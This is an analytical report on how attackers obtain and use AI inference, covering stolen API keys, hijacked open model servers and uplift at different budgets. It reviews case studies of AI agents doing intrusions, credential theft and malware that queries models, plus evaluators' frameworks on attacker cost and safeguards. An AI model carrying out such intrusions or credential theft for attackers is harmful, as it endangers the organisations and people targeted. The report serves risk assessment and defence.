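Stolen keys come last mainly because Fishbein gives them one point for the amount of use, based on the 99.5% of keys that were dead. That score is fair for an attacker who searches old public files but far too low for one who has just broken into a company, as the million-dollar bills show. Five points would raise stolen keys to 20, level with anonymous payment, so their rank depends on how the attacker gets the key.

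Unprotected servers are computers on which people run open-weight models without requiring a password. They come first because their owners don't know that strangers are using them, so nobody cuts off the access. Fishbein cites an earlier survey that found more than 175,000 of these servers running one popular program, and describes an operation that sells subscriptions to a service built on them.

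Hijacked servers are limited by the quality of their models. Most run ordinary open-weight models that fit on the owner's hardware, and an attacker could rent such models for very little. A hijacked server writing 100 tokens a second all day would produce 8.64 million tokens, worth $4.32 at Haiku 5.5's output price. A thief would need about 23,000 such servers to match one stolen account that runs up $100,000 a day in charges.

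One of these servers is enough for writing phishing emails, but even thousands may be useless for breaking into a company network, because weak models gain little from extra tokens. Some servers are more valuable because they pass requests on to commercial models using their owners' keys, so breaking into one is another way of stealing a key. On one of the platforms Fishbein scanned, about 24% of the open machines did this.

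### Who buys stolen access

The best evidence about what people do with stolen access is from 2024. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests that used stolen Amazon credentials, 61,000 of them within three hours one day in July. About 95% of the prompts it examined were role-playing conversations, most of them sexual. These users apparently wanted entertainment that providers restrict or charge a lot for. The prompts were 80% English and 10% Korean.

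Other users live where they can't buy access legally. Sysdig traced one set of prompts to a student at a Russian university who was using a stolen account for a degree project about building a chatbot. American technology companies had restricted their services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The project was harmless and would have been acceptable from a paying customer in another country. Unit 42 names regional restrictions and high prices as the two causes of the grey market.

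According to Unit 42, many customers of the grey market are developers who want a discount, and some don't suspect that the access is stolen. Unit 42 also warns that rival states could buy access to train their own models on the answers of leading ones, at a fraction of the usual development cost. Brucato raised a similar possibility in 2024. Neither gives an example, so this use is plausible but unproven in the cases they describe. It would need an enormous number of answers, which makes a large discount especially valuable.

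Attackers are among the buyers of stolen AI access. Sysdig describes an underground marketplace that sells it, and *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen keys. Some thieves also keep the access for their own attacks. In May 2026, a second group of hackers targeted METR, making heavy use of AI agents. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models.

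Nobody knows how large each group is. Sysdig could read prompts only when the thieves had failed to check whether the account was recording them, so its sample probably underrepresents careful criminals, who are more likely to check. The sample is also more than two years old, from before agents became common. Counting the customers of grey-market vendors wouldn't settle the question either, because many of those customers may never use a stolen account.

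An activity's share of prompts can also be very different from its share of inference. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are role-play messages of 5,000 tokens each, and the other five are from an agent that sends 400,000 tokens per request, the average for the 400-step session described earlier. The role-players use 475,000 tokens and the agent uses two million, so the agent uses about 81% of the tokens even though 95% of the requests in the log are role-play.

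## How uplift estimates change when someone else pays

An attacker with a few hundred dollars and a stolen account may be able to use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of inference. Researchers often estimate a model's uplift at a single budget. If the attacker can use much more or less inference than that budget buys, the estimate can be badly wrong.

### Uplift at different budgets

For an attacker who uses inference worth *B* dollars, the uplift is

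*U*(*B*) = *A*(*B*) − *A*₀

where *A*(*B*) is what the attacker achieves with that much inference and *A*₀ is what the same attacker achieves without the model. The achievement can be a chance of success, a number of victims or an amount of money.

An uplift estimate from a test at one budget may be far too low for an attacker who can spend more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If nobody succeeds without the model, an evaluator with the smaller budget would estimate the uplift at 5 percentage points instead of 30. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of security tasks by the hours they take a skilled person. The leading models completed tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and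 tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with a limit of 50 million.

An uplift estimate from a well-funded test may be far too high for a poorer attacker. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. A billion tokens cost $800 at 80 cents per million, the rate in the Claude Opus 4.6 run that Bowley describes. An attacker with $500 therefore could not finish a week-long task, even if the model had completed it in the test.

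Uplift can also shrink as the budget grows, because the attacker's best alternative may be another model that improves with spending. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and stopped each attempt when it reached a dollar limit. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a limit of 80 cents and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with the $2.10 limit, and most of its successes cost less than 80 cents. Its lead over DeepSeek was about 8 percentage points at the higher limit and probably larger at the lower one.

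### What limits each payer

| Who pays for the inference | What limits it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Money | The attacker stops, or saves up and continues |
| A provider, through a free or flat-rate plan | Usage caps | The attacker waits or opens another account |
| A victim | Time until someone notices, or a spending cap | Access ends, along with any unfinished work |
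| A state | Political priority | The project loses money, staff or computers to another one |

A state can afford any of the searches described so far. Whether it runs one depends on whether officials care enough about the target to assign staff who could be working on something else.

An attacker using a stolen account is limited by time rather than money. A paying attacker can try a few runs, study the results and continue next week, but a thief loses access once the victim cancels the key. The thief therefore has no reason to save tokens and does best by running as many agents at once as the account allows.

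Dividing work among stolen accounts suits some tasks much better than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing them among several shorter ones. Dividing them helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that changes with each step. Breaking into a company network is the second kind of task, because the agent has to find a password before it can use it. Opus 4.6's ten-hour run on AISI's simulated network could not have finished on an account that lasted eight hours, however much money the victim had, so a thief would need another account to continue.

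### A flaw search on different budgets

Searching a program for flaws is easier to divide. Suppose each run costs $10, about the average that AISI reports for security tests with a limit of 50 million tokens. Suppose also that each run has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a serious flaw and that the runs are independent. The chance of finding at least one flaw in *n* runs is then

1 − 0.999^*n*

Increasing an attacker's budget from $500 to $50,000 raises the number of runs they can afford from 50 to 5,000 and their chance of success from 4.9% to 99.3%.

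A third attacker has stolen an account and can use it for eight hours. At $100,000 a day, about the rate on the worst days in Google's cases, the attacker uses $33,333 of inference in that time. That pays for 3,333 runs, which give a 96.4% chance of success. The table also includes a theft at METR's average daily loss and a theft from an account with a spending cap.

| Source of inference | Value | Runs | Chance of at least one flaw |
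|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own money | $500 | 50 | 4.9% |
| Stolen account with an $1,800 cap | $1,800 | 180 | 16.5% |
| Stolen account, eight hours at $29,000 a day | $9,667 | 967 | 62% |
| Stolen account, eight hours at $100,000 a day | $33,333 | 3,333 | 96.4% |
| Attacker's own money | $50,000 | 5,000 | 99.3% |

To turn these chances into uplift, we also need to know what each attacker could do without the model. Suppose $500 buys five hours of a skilled researcher's time, which gives a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw. By the same formula, $50,000 of the researcher's time gives a 39% chance. The uplift is then about 4 percentage points for the attacker with $500 and 60 points for the one with $50,000.

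A thief who has only $500 of their own gets an uplift of 96 percentage points from the stolen $33,333 account. This is far more than the rich attacker gets, because the thief could not have hired the researcher for long, though the rich attacker is still slightly more likely to succeed. If the thief could sell the stolen access at half price and spend the proceeds on the researcher, their chance of success without the model would be about 16% and the uplift about 81 points.

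The 96.4% also depends on the thief using the account fast enough. At the pace of the Opus 4.6 run, 50 million tokens take five hours. If every run were that long, each would have to start within the first three hours, and the thief would need over 3,000 agents working at once. With a rate limit that allowed only 100 agents, the thief would finish 100 runs and have a 9.5% chance of success. The attacker with $50,000 could finish all 5,000 runs under the same limit in just over ten days. A rate limit can therefore hinder a thief much more than someone who pays.

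### When runs fail for the same reason

Runs are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Often they aren't independent. For example, a model that misinterprets an unusual piece of code may make the same mistake in every run.

Suppose the model can never find a flaw in nine out of ten programs, and has a 1 in 100 chance per run of finding one in the tenth. The average chance per run is still 1 in 1,000, but the attacker doesn't know which kind of program they have chosen.

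| Budget | If runs are independent | If nine programs in ten are hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| $33,333 from a stolen account | 96.4% | 10% |
| $50,000 | 99.3% | 10% |

The attacker with $500 loses almost nothing, since 50 runs would probably have failed anyway. The larger budgets lose most of their value, because thousands of runs go into a program where none can succeed. Someone who needs a flaw in one particular program can't do much about this, but a criminal who would accept a flaw in any program can divide the 5,000 runs among 100 programs, which raises the chance of success back to 98%. Free inference therefore helps this criminal more than it helps a spy with one target.

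Average scores don't show this difference. A 5% success rate could mean that a model solves every task one time in 20, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Making 25 attempts at a task gives a 72% chance of at least one success in the first case, but doesn't help in the second. Real results probably fall somewhere in between. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Short runs on such tasks tend to all fail because they stop too soon.

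### Laboratory work

Who pays for the model hardly matters in a task where laboratory skill is the main obstacle. Suppose the model's advice, which costs about $65, raises a novice's chance of completing eight weeks of laboratory work from 4% to 5%. The results of the biology trial are compatible with a difference this small.

With $500 for inference, the novice can buy all the advice they have time to use, and their chance of success is 5%. Raising the budget to $50,000 doesn't change that, because more advice doesn't give them practical skill or another eight weeks. The uplift is one percentage point with either budget. The stolen account might be worse than paying, since its eight hours would cover only two of the trial's 39 sessions, while $65 would buy help throughout the project.

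Extra tokens help with some tasks and not others, and AISI suggests this is because they achieve little where feedback is weak or absent. An agent that writes an exploit can run it, see that it failed and try again. A model advising a novice on growing cells may get the result days later, from someone who can't describe what went wrong. The closest comparison in McFadyen and colleagues' tests is HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million improved scores by only about 0.3 points.

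Who pays also matters little when a task needs so few tokens that almost any criminal could afford them, as with Raz and colleagues' ransomware prototype.

### How evaluators treat the attacker's costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require months of expert work. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track a basket of groceries to measure inflation. To choose the attacks, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. They then looked for the stages that cost attackers the most, because cheaper help with an easy stage changes little.

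Their examples of cost measures are the time a task takes, the success rate, the skill the attacker needs and how easily the attack can be repeated on other targets, but not the price of inference. In their own test, Gemini 2.0 Flash could take 30 steps per challenge, with one command per step, and solved 11 of 50 challenges. At 2,000 tokens a step, the software would resend less than a million tokens of history over 30 steps, about a fiftieth of AISI's later limit. The low limit may not have mattered much for that model, which often got stuck repeating small variations of the same idea, but it would matter for the models of 2026.

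*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, estimates the damage from nine kinds of attack. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a success. Experts, or language models playing experts, estimated how these factors would change if an AI model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

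Murray and colleagues assume that all attackers, from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies, have unrestricted access to the model, but they measure its ability by the hardest task it can complete in a single try. That may be about right for an amateur with little money, but it probably understates what the model would do for a state agency, which can try thousands of times. The calculation could account for inference budgets by including the number of attempts an attacker can afford and the chance of success. Murray and colleagues already suggest a similar adjustment for safeguards, multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past them.

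Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count the attacker's cost in time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In theirs, the annual risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Uplift is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. Safeguards reduce uplift by making the attacker spend longer on the same requests. For example, 90 requests at three a day take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, an attacker who gives up after 40 never finishes.

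The calculation assumes that extra requests beyond a fixed daily number don't help. That is reasonable for a novice in a laboratory, but in a search for flaws the advantage comes entirely from the extra runs. Clymer and colleagues also limit the case to novices with less than $30,000. A thief using a stolen account at $100,000 a day would pass that amount in just over seven hours, so a person's own wealth is a poor guide to how much inference they can use. The calculation could account for theft through the time it takes to regain access after a ban. Clymer and colleagues propose that a separate team measure that time, with experts estimating the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

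OpenAI's published thresholds describe what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company also considers how likely severe harm is in actual use, given its safeguards. According to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*, a model has "High" cyber capability if it could automate cyber operations from end to end or automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. The definition, as reported, includes no cost limit. A model that finds a serious flaw for $20 and one that does so for $20,000 could both qualify, although far more criminals could afford the first.

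OpenAI may soon change this. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the thresholds. A new version could specify the budget at which a model has to show each ability.

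Anthropic reported the number of runs and the total cost of its OpenBSD search. Kassianik and colleagues note that Anthropic and AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview with budgets of millions of tokens. AISI says that some organisations now report their limits, but that the practice isn't consistent.

| Source | Limit on the model | How the attacker's cost enters |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 30 steps per challenge | Time, success rate, skill and ease of repetition |
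| Murray and colleagues | One try per benchmark task | Not one of the four risk factors |
| Clymer and colleagues | A fixed number of useful requests a day | Time |
| McFadyen and colleagues | 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt | Tokens |
| Kassianik and colleagues | 75 cents to $4.20 per attempt | Providers' prices |
| OpenAI's "High" threshold | None in the reported definition | Not in the reported definition |

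Of these, only Kassianik and colleagues set the limit in dollars at the prices a paying customer faces, so their results describe an attacker who pays the bill. Token limits are easier to adapt, because a reader can multiply the tokens by whatever a particular attacker pays per token, even if that is zero.

### How large a budget to test

Evaluators who use small token budgets can miss dangerous abilities. AISI found that no model completed its simulated network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. Small budgets also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the length of tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had used the lower limit for its published trend so that it could compare models.

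Falling prices strengthen the case for testing with large budgets. If the price of a given ability falls 3.4-fold a year, as Zhang and colleagues estimate, a search that costs $50,000 now will cost $500 in under four years. A test with a $50,000 budget today therefore shows what attackers with $500 may be able to do by then.

A generous token limit isn't enough if the evaluator makes only a few attempts. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of conditions. If a run has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an evaluator who makes five runs has only a 0.5% chance of seeing any success. At $10 a run, an attacker with $50,000 could make 5,000 attempts and would almost certainly succeed. To have a 95% chance of seeing a success, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs, costing $30,000 for a single program. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs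 from cheaper ones.

Most criminals probably can't spend $50,000 on a search, so a provider that plans for attackers who can may restrict many legitimate users unnecessarily. McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring at both low and high budgets, since the low-budget results show what attackers with few resources could do.

Well-funded tests can also give an agent unrealistically good feedback. In the security tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent could see whether it had succeeded and could keep trying. On a set of difficult academic questions, repeated submissions improved results by 9.3 percentage points when the agent wasn't told whether its answers were right, and by 25.2 points when it was. An attacker who searches for flaws in their own copy of a program gets similar feedback by running the exploit, but inside a company's network, each failed attempt might alert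 the defenders. Results from large-budget tests are therefore more believable for flaw searches than for break-ins.

Defenders may not be able to keep up with attackers by spending more. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents use a company's security records to investigate a simulated break-in. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a much smaller gain than on the hacking challenges. The result covers one model on an old public exercise, and some models may have seen the answers in training, but it suggests that extra tokens help more with attacking than with investigating.

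Even if most criminals have small budgets, they may not carry out most of the successful attacks. Suppose 95% of attackers have $500 for the flaw search, 4% have the $33,333 stolen account and 1% have $50,000. If runs are independent, about 9.5% of all attackers find a flaw, and the 5% with a stolen account or $50,000 make up just over half of those who do. If instead only 1% have a stolen account and everyone else has $500, the thieves' share of the successes falls to about 17%. Nobody knows the real proportions. If evaluators publish results for a range of budgets, readers can apply their own estimates of those proportions, which they can't do with a single score.

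## What reported attacks show

If the price of inference affects misuse, we would expect attackers to have used AI early for cheap text tasks such as writing phishing emails, because almost anyone can afford them. We would expect attacks that need many tokens to have come first from people with a rich sponsor or stolen access. We would also expect AI to have changed little where attackers mainly lack something a model can't supply, such as laboratory skill.

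Reports of real attacks from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit these predictions. They don't prove that price is the reason, because the cheapest tasks are often also the easiest, and states have skilled staff as well as money.

### Who paid in eleven reported cases

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security services. The largest source is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a series with further editions in February, May and September 2026. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes break-ins by a Chinese state group. Clark's *LLMjacking evolved* (2026) describes an attack tool that Sysdig observed in June. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covers propaganda.

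| Actor and date | Task | Model access | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian state group, mid-2025 | Malware called LameHug asked a model for commands to collect files in Ukraine | Open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face | Probably the owners of stolen API keys | Used in real attacks |
| Unidentified thieves, August 2025 | Malware hidden in Nx, a tool for building software, searched developers' computers for passwords and keys | AI tools the developers had already installed | The victims | Stole developers' credentials |
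| Chinese state group, September 2025 | Break into about 30 organisations | Claude | Not reported | A few break-ins succeeded |
| Several state groups, late 2025 | Research, phishing and coding | Gemini and other models | Not reported | Faster work, no breakthrough |
| North Korean state group, reported May 2026 | Study known flaws and test exploits | Probably Gemini | Not reported | More working exploits |
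| Criminals working together, reported May 2026 | Find and exploit an unknown flaw | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | Unknown | Google may have prevented its use |
| Suspected criminal, spring 2026 | Collect passwords and keys on a large scale | AI coding chatbot, with the attack running in a victim's cloud | The victim paid for the cloud; the chatbot's payer is unknown | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |
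| Unidentified developer, June 2026 | Build an automated attack tool | Someone else's unprotected server | The server's owner | Tested only on private practice targets |
| Suspected China-linked group, reported September 2026 | Not reported | Open-weight model in victims' clouds | The victims | Unknown |
| Criminal seller, 2026 | Sell a tool that searches for flaws | Stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys | The keys' owners | Unverified |
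| Russian and Iranian propagandists, reported October 2026 | Fake documents, articles and comments | ChatGPT | Not reported | Some Russian claims drew official denials |

In six of the eleven cases, somebody other than the attacker paid, or probably paid, for at least some of the computing. In the other five, nobody has said who paid. No case shows an attacker paying list price, but investigators have little reason to mention an ordinary paid account, so this doesn't mean that attackers rarely pay.

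Several of the thieves saved very little money. LameHug sent only short requests. If each infected computer used 500 input and 500 output tokens, the cost per computer with Claude Haiku 5.5 would be 0.03 cents. The Nx malware started a longer search, but 20 steps on Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost less than a dollar under the assumptions used earlier for agents. A developer with a flat monthly plan might have paid nothing extra. The stolen credentials can be worth far more than the inference used to find them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used a language model to help collect credentials and went from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud in less than 72 hours.

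The tool that Sysdig observed made hundreds of model calls per attack. If an attack took 1,000 calls, each with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it would cost 75 cents with Haiku 5.5 and $60 with Claude Fable 5.2. The tool's settings listed three commercial models and four open-weight ones, and Clark infers that the developer had replaced paid access with the free server. Clark concludes that the cost of running such tools is falling towards zero for anyone willing to steal computing power. But most of the open-weight models listed are so small that paying to run the tool with models of that size already cost almost nothing.

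These attackers probably had other reasons to avoid paying, such as the risk of a ban and the payment trail that Fishbein describes. Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that running an open-weight model inside a victim's cloud also avoids some of the monitoring that AI companies do. The group suspected of this had kept access to some research networks for more than a year, so secrecy was surely worth more to it than the tokens. In the profit condition, these thieves reduced friction (*F*) and expected punishment (*P*) much more than inference costs (*rT*), so a higher list price for cheap models wouldn't have stopped them.

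Even state groups sometimes try to save money. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described one China-linked group that combined accounts from several AI companies and shared their cost, and another that tried to exploit free trials of premium plans. Google thinks these tactics help the groups avoid paying and keep access when accounts are banned. A government could easily afford the subscriptions, but the hackers may have a fixed budget, or may work for a contractor that keeps any money it doesn't spend.

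### Cheap text came first

Attackers of every kind now use AI for text. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that they mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. State groups from Iran and North Korea used Gemini to study the people they planned to deceive and invent believable reasons for contacting them, and the Iranian group also used it to translate. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports similar uses among ordinary criminals, who also use AI to forge documents and sort stolen data. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's group, now assumes that every attacker uses AI in some way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

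This matches the economic account's prediction and the finding that models wrote at least half of detected spam by April 2025. But these tasks also need no technical skill, and models are unlikely to refuse them, since a request to translate a polite email looks harmless. People would probably have started with them even if all inference were free.

Malware that queries a model while it runs also tends to use few tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a program that sends Gemini a fixed request and receives code for the next stage of an attack. The requests looked so ordinary that Google doubted anyone would recognise them as malicious without knowing their source. Another program, which takes over Android phones, sends descriptions of the screen to a small, cheap Gemini model. Higher prices could hardly prevent attacks like these, and neither could a usage cap, unless one account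 served many infected devices.

### Who ran the expensive attacks

The Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was one of the first known attacks in which agents did most of the work. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* puts their share at 80% to 90%, with people still involved. Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the attackers used. If they made ten attempts on each of 30 targets, and each attempt cost $80, as one long run did on AISI's simulated network, the inference would have cost $24,000. A state could easily pay that, but many small criminals could not.

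Other state groups also used models heavily. The North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether its exploits worked. Google thinks building such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI. A suspected China-linked group directed agents at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform.

The heaviest reported use is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some distillation campaigns against Google's models involved more than 100 million prompts. At Sonnet 5.5's rates, 100 million prompts would cost $1.2 million if each used 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. The people behind these campaigns used stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts, partly to hide where the prompts came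 from. Google attributed earlier attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, who presumably care about a bill of that size.

Within months of the state attacks, criminals were running similar ones. In the spring 2026 case, the attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions, and the chatbot planned, built and ran a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, Google had seen the hacking techniques before, but not agents combining them so quickly and independently. The inference may not have cost much. AISI's $80 run took about ten hours, so ten agents spending at the same rate for six hours would cost about $480. A criminal could have made more than that from a few good credentials.

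The criminals who planned to use a previously unknown flaw in May 2026 don't fit the prediction neatly either, since no one has reported a sponsor or a stolen account. They might have paid for the search themselves. Google describes them as prominent, and successful criminals can use money from earlier crimes to afford a search, even one that costs $20,000, like Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

By September 2026, people with fewer resources were doing similar work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary of the report, a group of Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, and AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Expensive attacks may therefore have started with states and spread to criminals and then students as prices fell. But over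 the same period the models improved and instructions for using them spread, and either change could produce the same sequence.

As of September, Google had seen no attack in which AI handled every stage without people, and one China-linked group had tried to build a system for the early stages and failed. That finding may already be out of date. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group subtitled the next report in its series *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* and wrote that attackers were increasingly using teams of autonomous agents.

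### Where attackers needed something else

Propaganda changed less than hacking. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Russian, Iranian, Chinese and Saudi propagandists used Gemini to write articles, produce images and help with coding. Google had not found the resulting material in circulation, and none of the propagandists had gained a major new ability. By September, Google had not seen anyone successfully use interactive AI bots in a real influence campaign.

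The campaigns that OpenAI reported in October show that propagandists need more than AI-written text. Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

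Writing 100 articles of 1,500 tokens each costs about $6 with Fable 5.2. Persuading a dozen outlets to publish them takes contacts, patience and a believable identity, and running a fake research centre takes staff and an office. The campaigns reached people through the outlets and the centre, which were more expensive, while the part of the campaigns that AI could produce in almost unlimited amounts had little effect. This fits Musser's calculation that inference is a tiny share of the cost of propaganda.

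Attackers can also need more than AI to exploit a flaw they found with it. The flaw that criminals planned to use in May let them skip the second login step of a popular administration tool, but they still needed each victim's username and password. Cheaper inference would help them find more flaws of this kind, but it would not give them the passwords they need to exploit them.

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. A news story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to such weapons. The story doesn't establish that anyone came close to making one, and the laboratory would have cost far more than the model. This evidence is therefore consistent with the economic account but does little to support it.

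### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

Totals for all attackers avoid some of the problems of individual cases. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck. The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

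A constant share means that the number of exploited flaws grew as fast as the total. At 1.4%, attackers exploit about 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws and about 1,400 of 100,000. With that doubling, a company that uses the affected software has about twice as many exploited flaws to fix, and still has to pick each one out of roughly 70 others that attackers ignore.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited didn't fall, though it should have if AI had only helped defenders find obscure flaws that no attacker wanted. This suggests that either the new flaws are about as useful to attackers as the old ones, or attackers have also become faster at exploiting them. Exploiting a published flaw should need less inference than finding a new one, because the attacker can skip the search. Falling prices might therefore have helped attackers who couldn't afford a search of their own.

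However, the figures can't show how much AI contributed to the attacks, because attackers may have exploited the extra flaws with ordinary tools. Flaws recorded in October have also had less time to attract attackers than those recorded in January, so the final share for 2026 may be higher than 1.4%. A flaw that harmed one company also counts equally with one that harmed a million people.

### What criminals say to each other

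Criminal forums provide evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on AI providers' monitoring. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. They consider two ways AI could change cybercrime. The more dramatic is that one person could buy software that does the work of a whole gang. The milder is that chatbots could help beginners write code but leave the criminal economy much as it was.

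They found little disruption of either kind. Skilled criminals used AI for ordinary programming help, in place of reference sheets and code copied from websites. It helped beginners little, because they could already download working scripts. AI did make a difference in activities where criminals had already automated much of the work, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and carrying out some romance scams. Most criminals who used AI used mainstream products rather than models built for crime.

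These results support the prediction about cheap text, but they make price look unimportant for everyone else. Beginners can already rerun a finished script for free, so even free inference helps them little. Hughes and colleagues deliberately leave out states and serious organised crime, the groups most likely to run expensive agents. Their paper also appeared in March 2026, before most of the agent cases in the table.

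Newer forum data show fast-growing interest in AI. Pogorelec reports that in the security company Bitsight's study of 16 forums from February to August 2026, mentions of AI agents and two related topics rose by 67%. AI-related discussion as a whole grew by 45%, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Bitsight thinks police action and moves to private channels explain part of the fall, so these figures don't show that criminals gave up ransomware for AI. Forum discussion is also a poor measure of use, because some of it is criminals discussing the news.

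The seller of the flaw-searching tool advertised on one of these forums claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Bitsight couldn't verify this, and a seller has reason to exaggerate. The tool lets buyers set a spending limit, even though the owner of the stolen key pays. A limit makes sense if a key that runs up a huge bill soon stops working, so buyers apparently don't treat stolen inference as free.

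Forum members can buy access to open-weight models very cheaply. One reseller charged 5.3 cents per million input tokens for a GLM model, compared with $1.12 from the developer. An attack that sends 100 million input tokens would cost $5.30 at the reseller's rate instead of $112. If price were the main obstacle to automated attacks, they should be common among these customers. The model's limited ability may be the obstacle instead, since an open-weight GLM model stalled in AISI's network test while the best closed models kept improving.

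### What the record leaves out

An AI company can see what happens on its own accounts but very little of what happens elsewhere. Google never identified the model behind the flaw reported in May. It inferred AI use from the criminals' code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. A more careful group would have deleted these signs. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no account to examine.

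Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is much better for studying ordinary attackers, but it includes only those Anthropic's safeguards or investigators caught.

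Heavy users are more likely to be caught, so they are overrepresented among detected attackers. Suppose each malicious request has a one in 10,000 chance of detection. A fraudster who makes 100 requests has a 1% chance of being caught, and someone running agents that make 10,000 requests has a 63% chance. If there are 10,000 such fraudsters and 100 people with agents, the provider catches about 100 fraudsters and 63 agent users. Fraudsters outnumber agent users 100 to one, but by less than two to one in the provider's records. If the provider then publishes only its most novel cases, those may not include any of the fraudsters.

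The same effect probably makes stolen access look more important than it is, because researchers who monitor unprotected servers won't find attackers who pay for a model. Sysdig learned about the June tool because it could observe the server that the developer had hijacked. Zenity Labs, a security research group, similarly found other attack tools connected to strangers' servers, including one whose operator hadn't yet given it a target.

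Financial interests can affect how companies describe what they find. Sysdig, Bitsight and Rapid7 sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when customers worry about new ones. AI companies want to appear vigilant, and a report that their model carried out most of an espionage campaign also advertises what the model can do. Hughes and colleagues argue that exaggerated warnings about AI attract investment and encourage regulation that favours large companies. These incentives don't make the individual facts wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to findings that go against a company's interest, such as Rapid7's observation that criminals aren't adopting autonomous hacking systems as expected.

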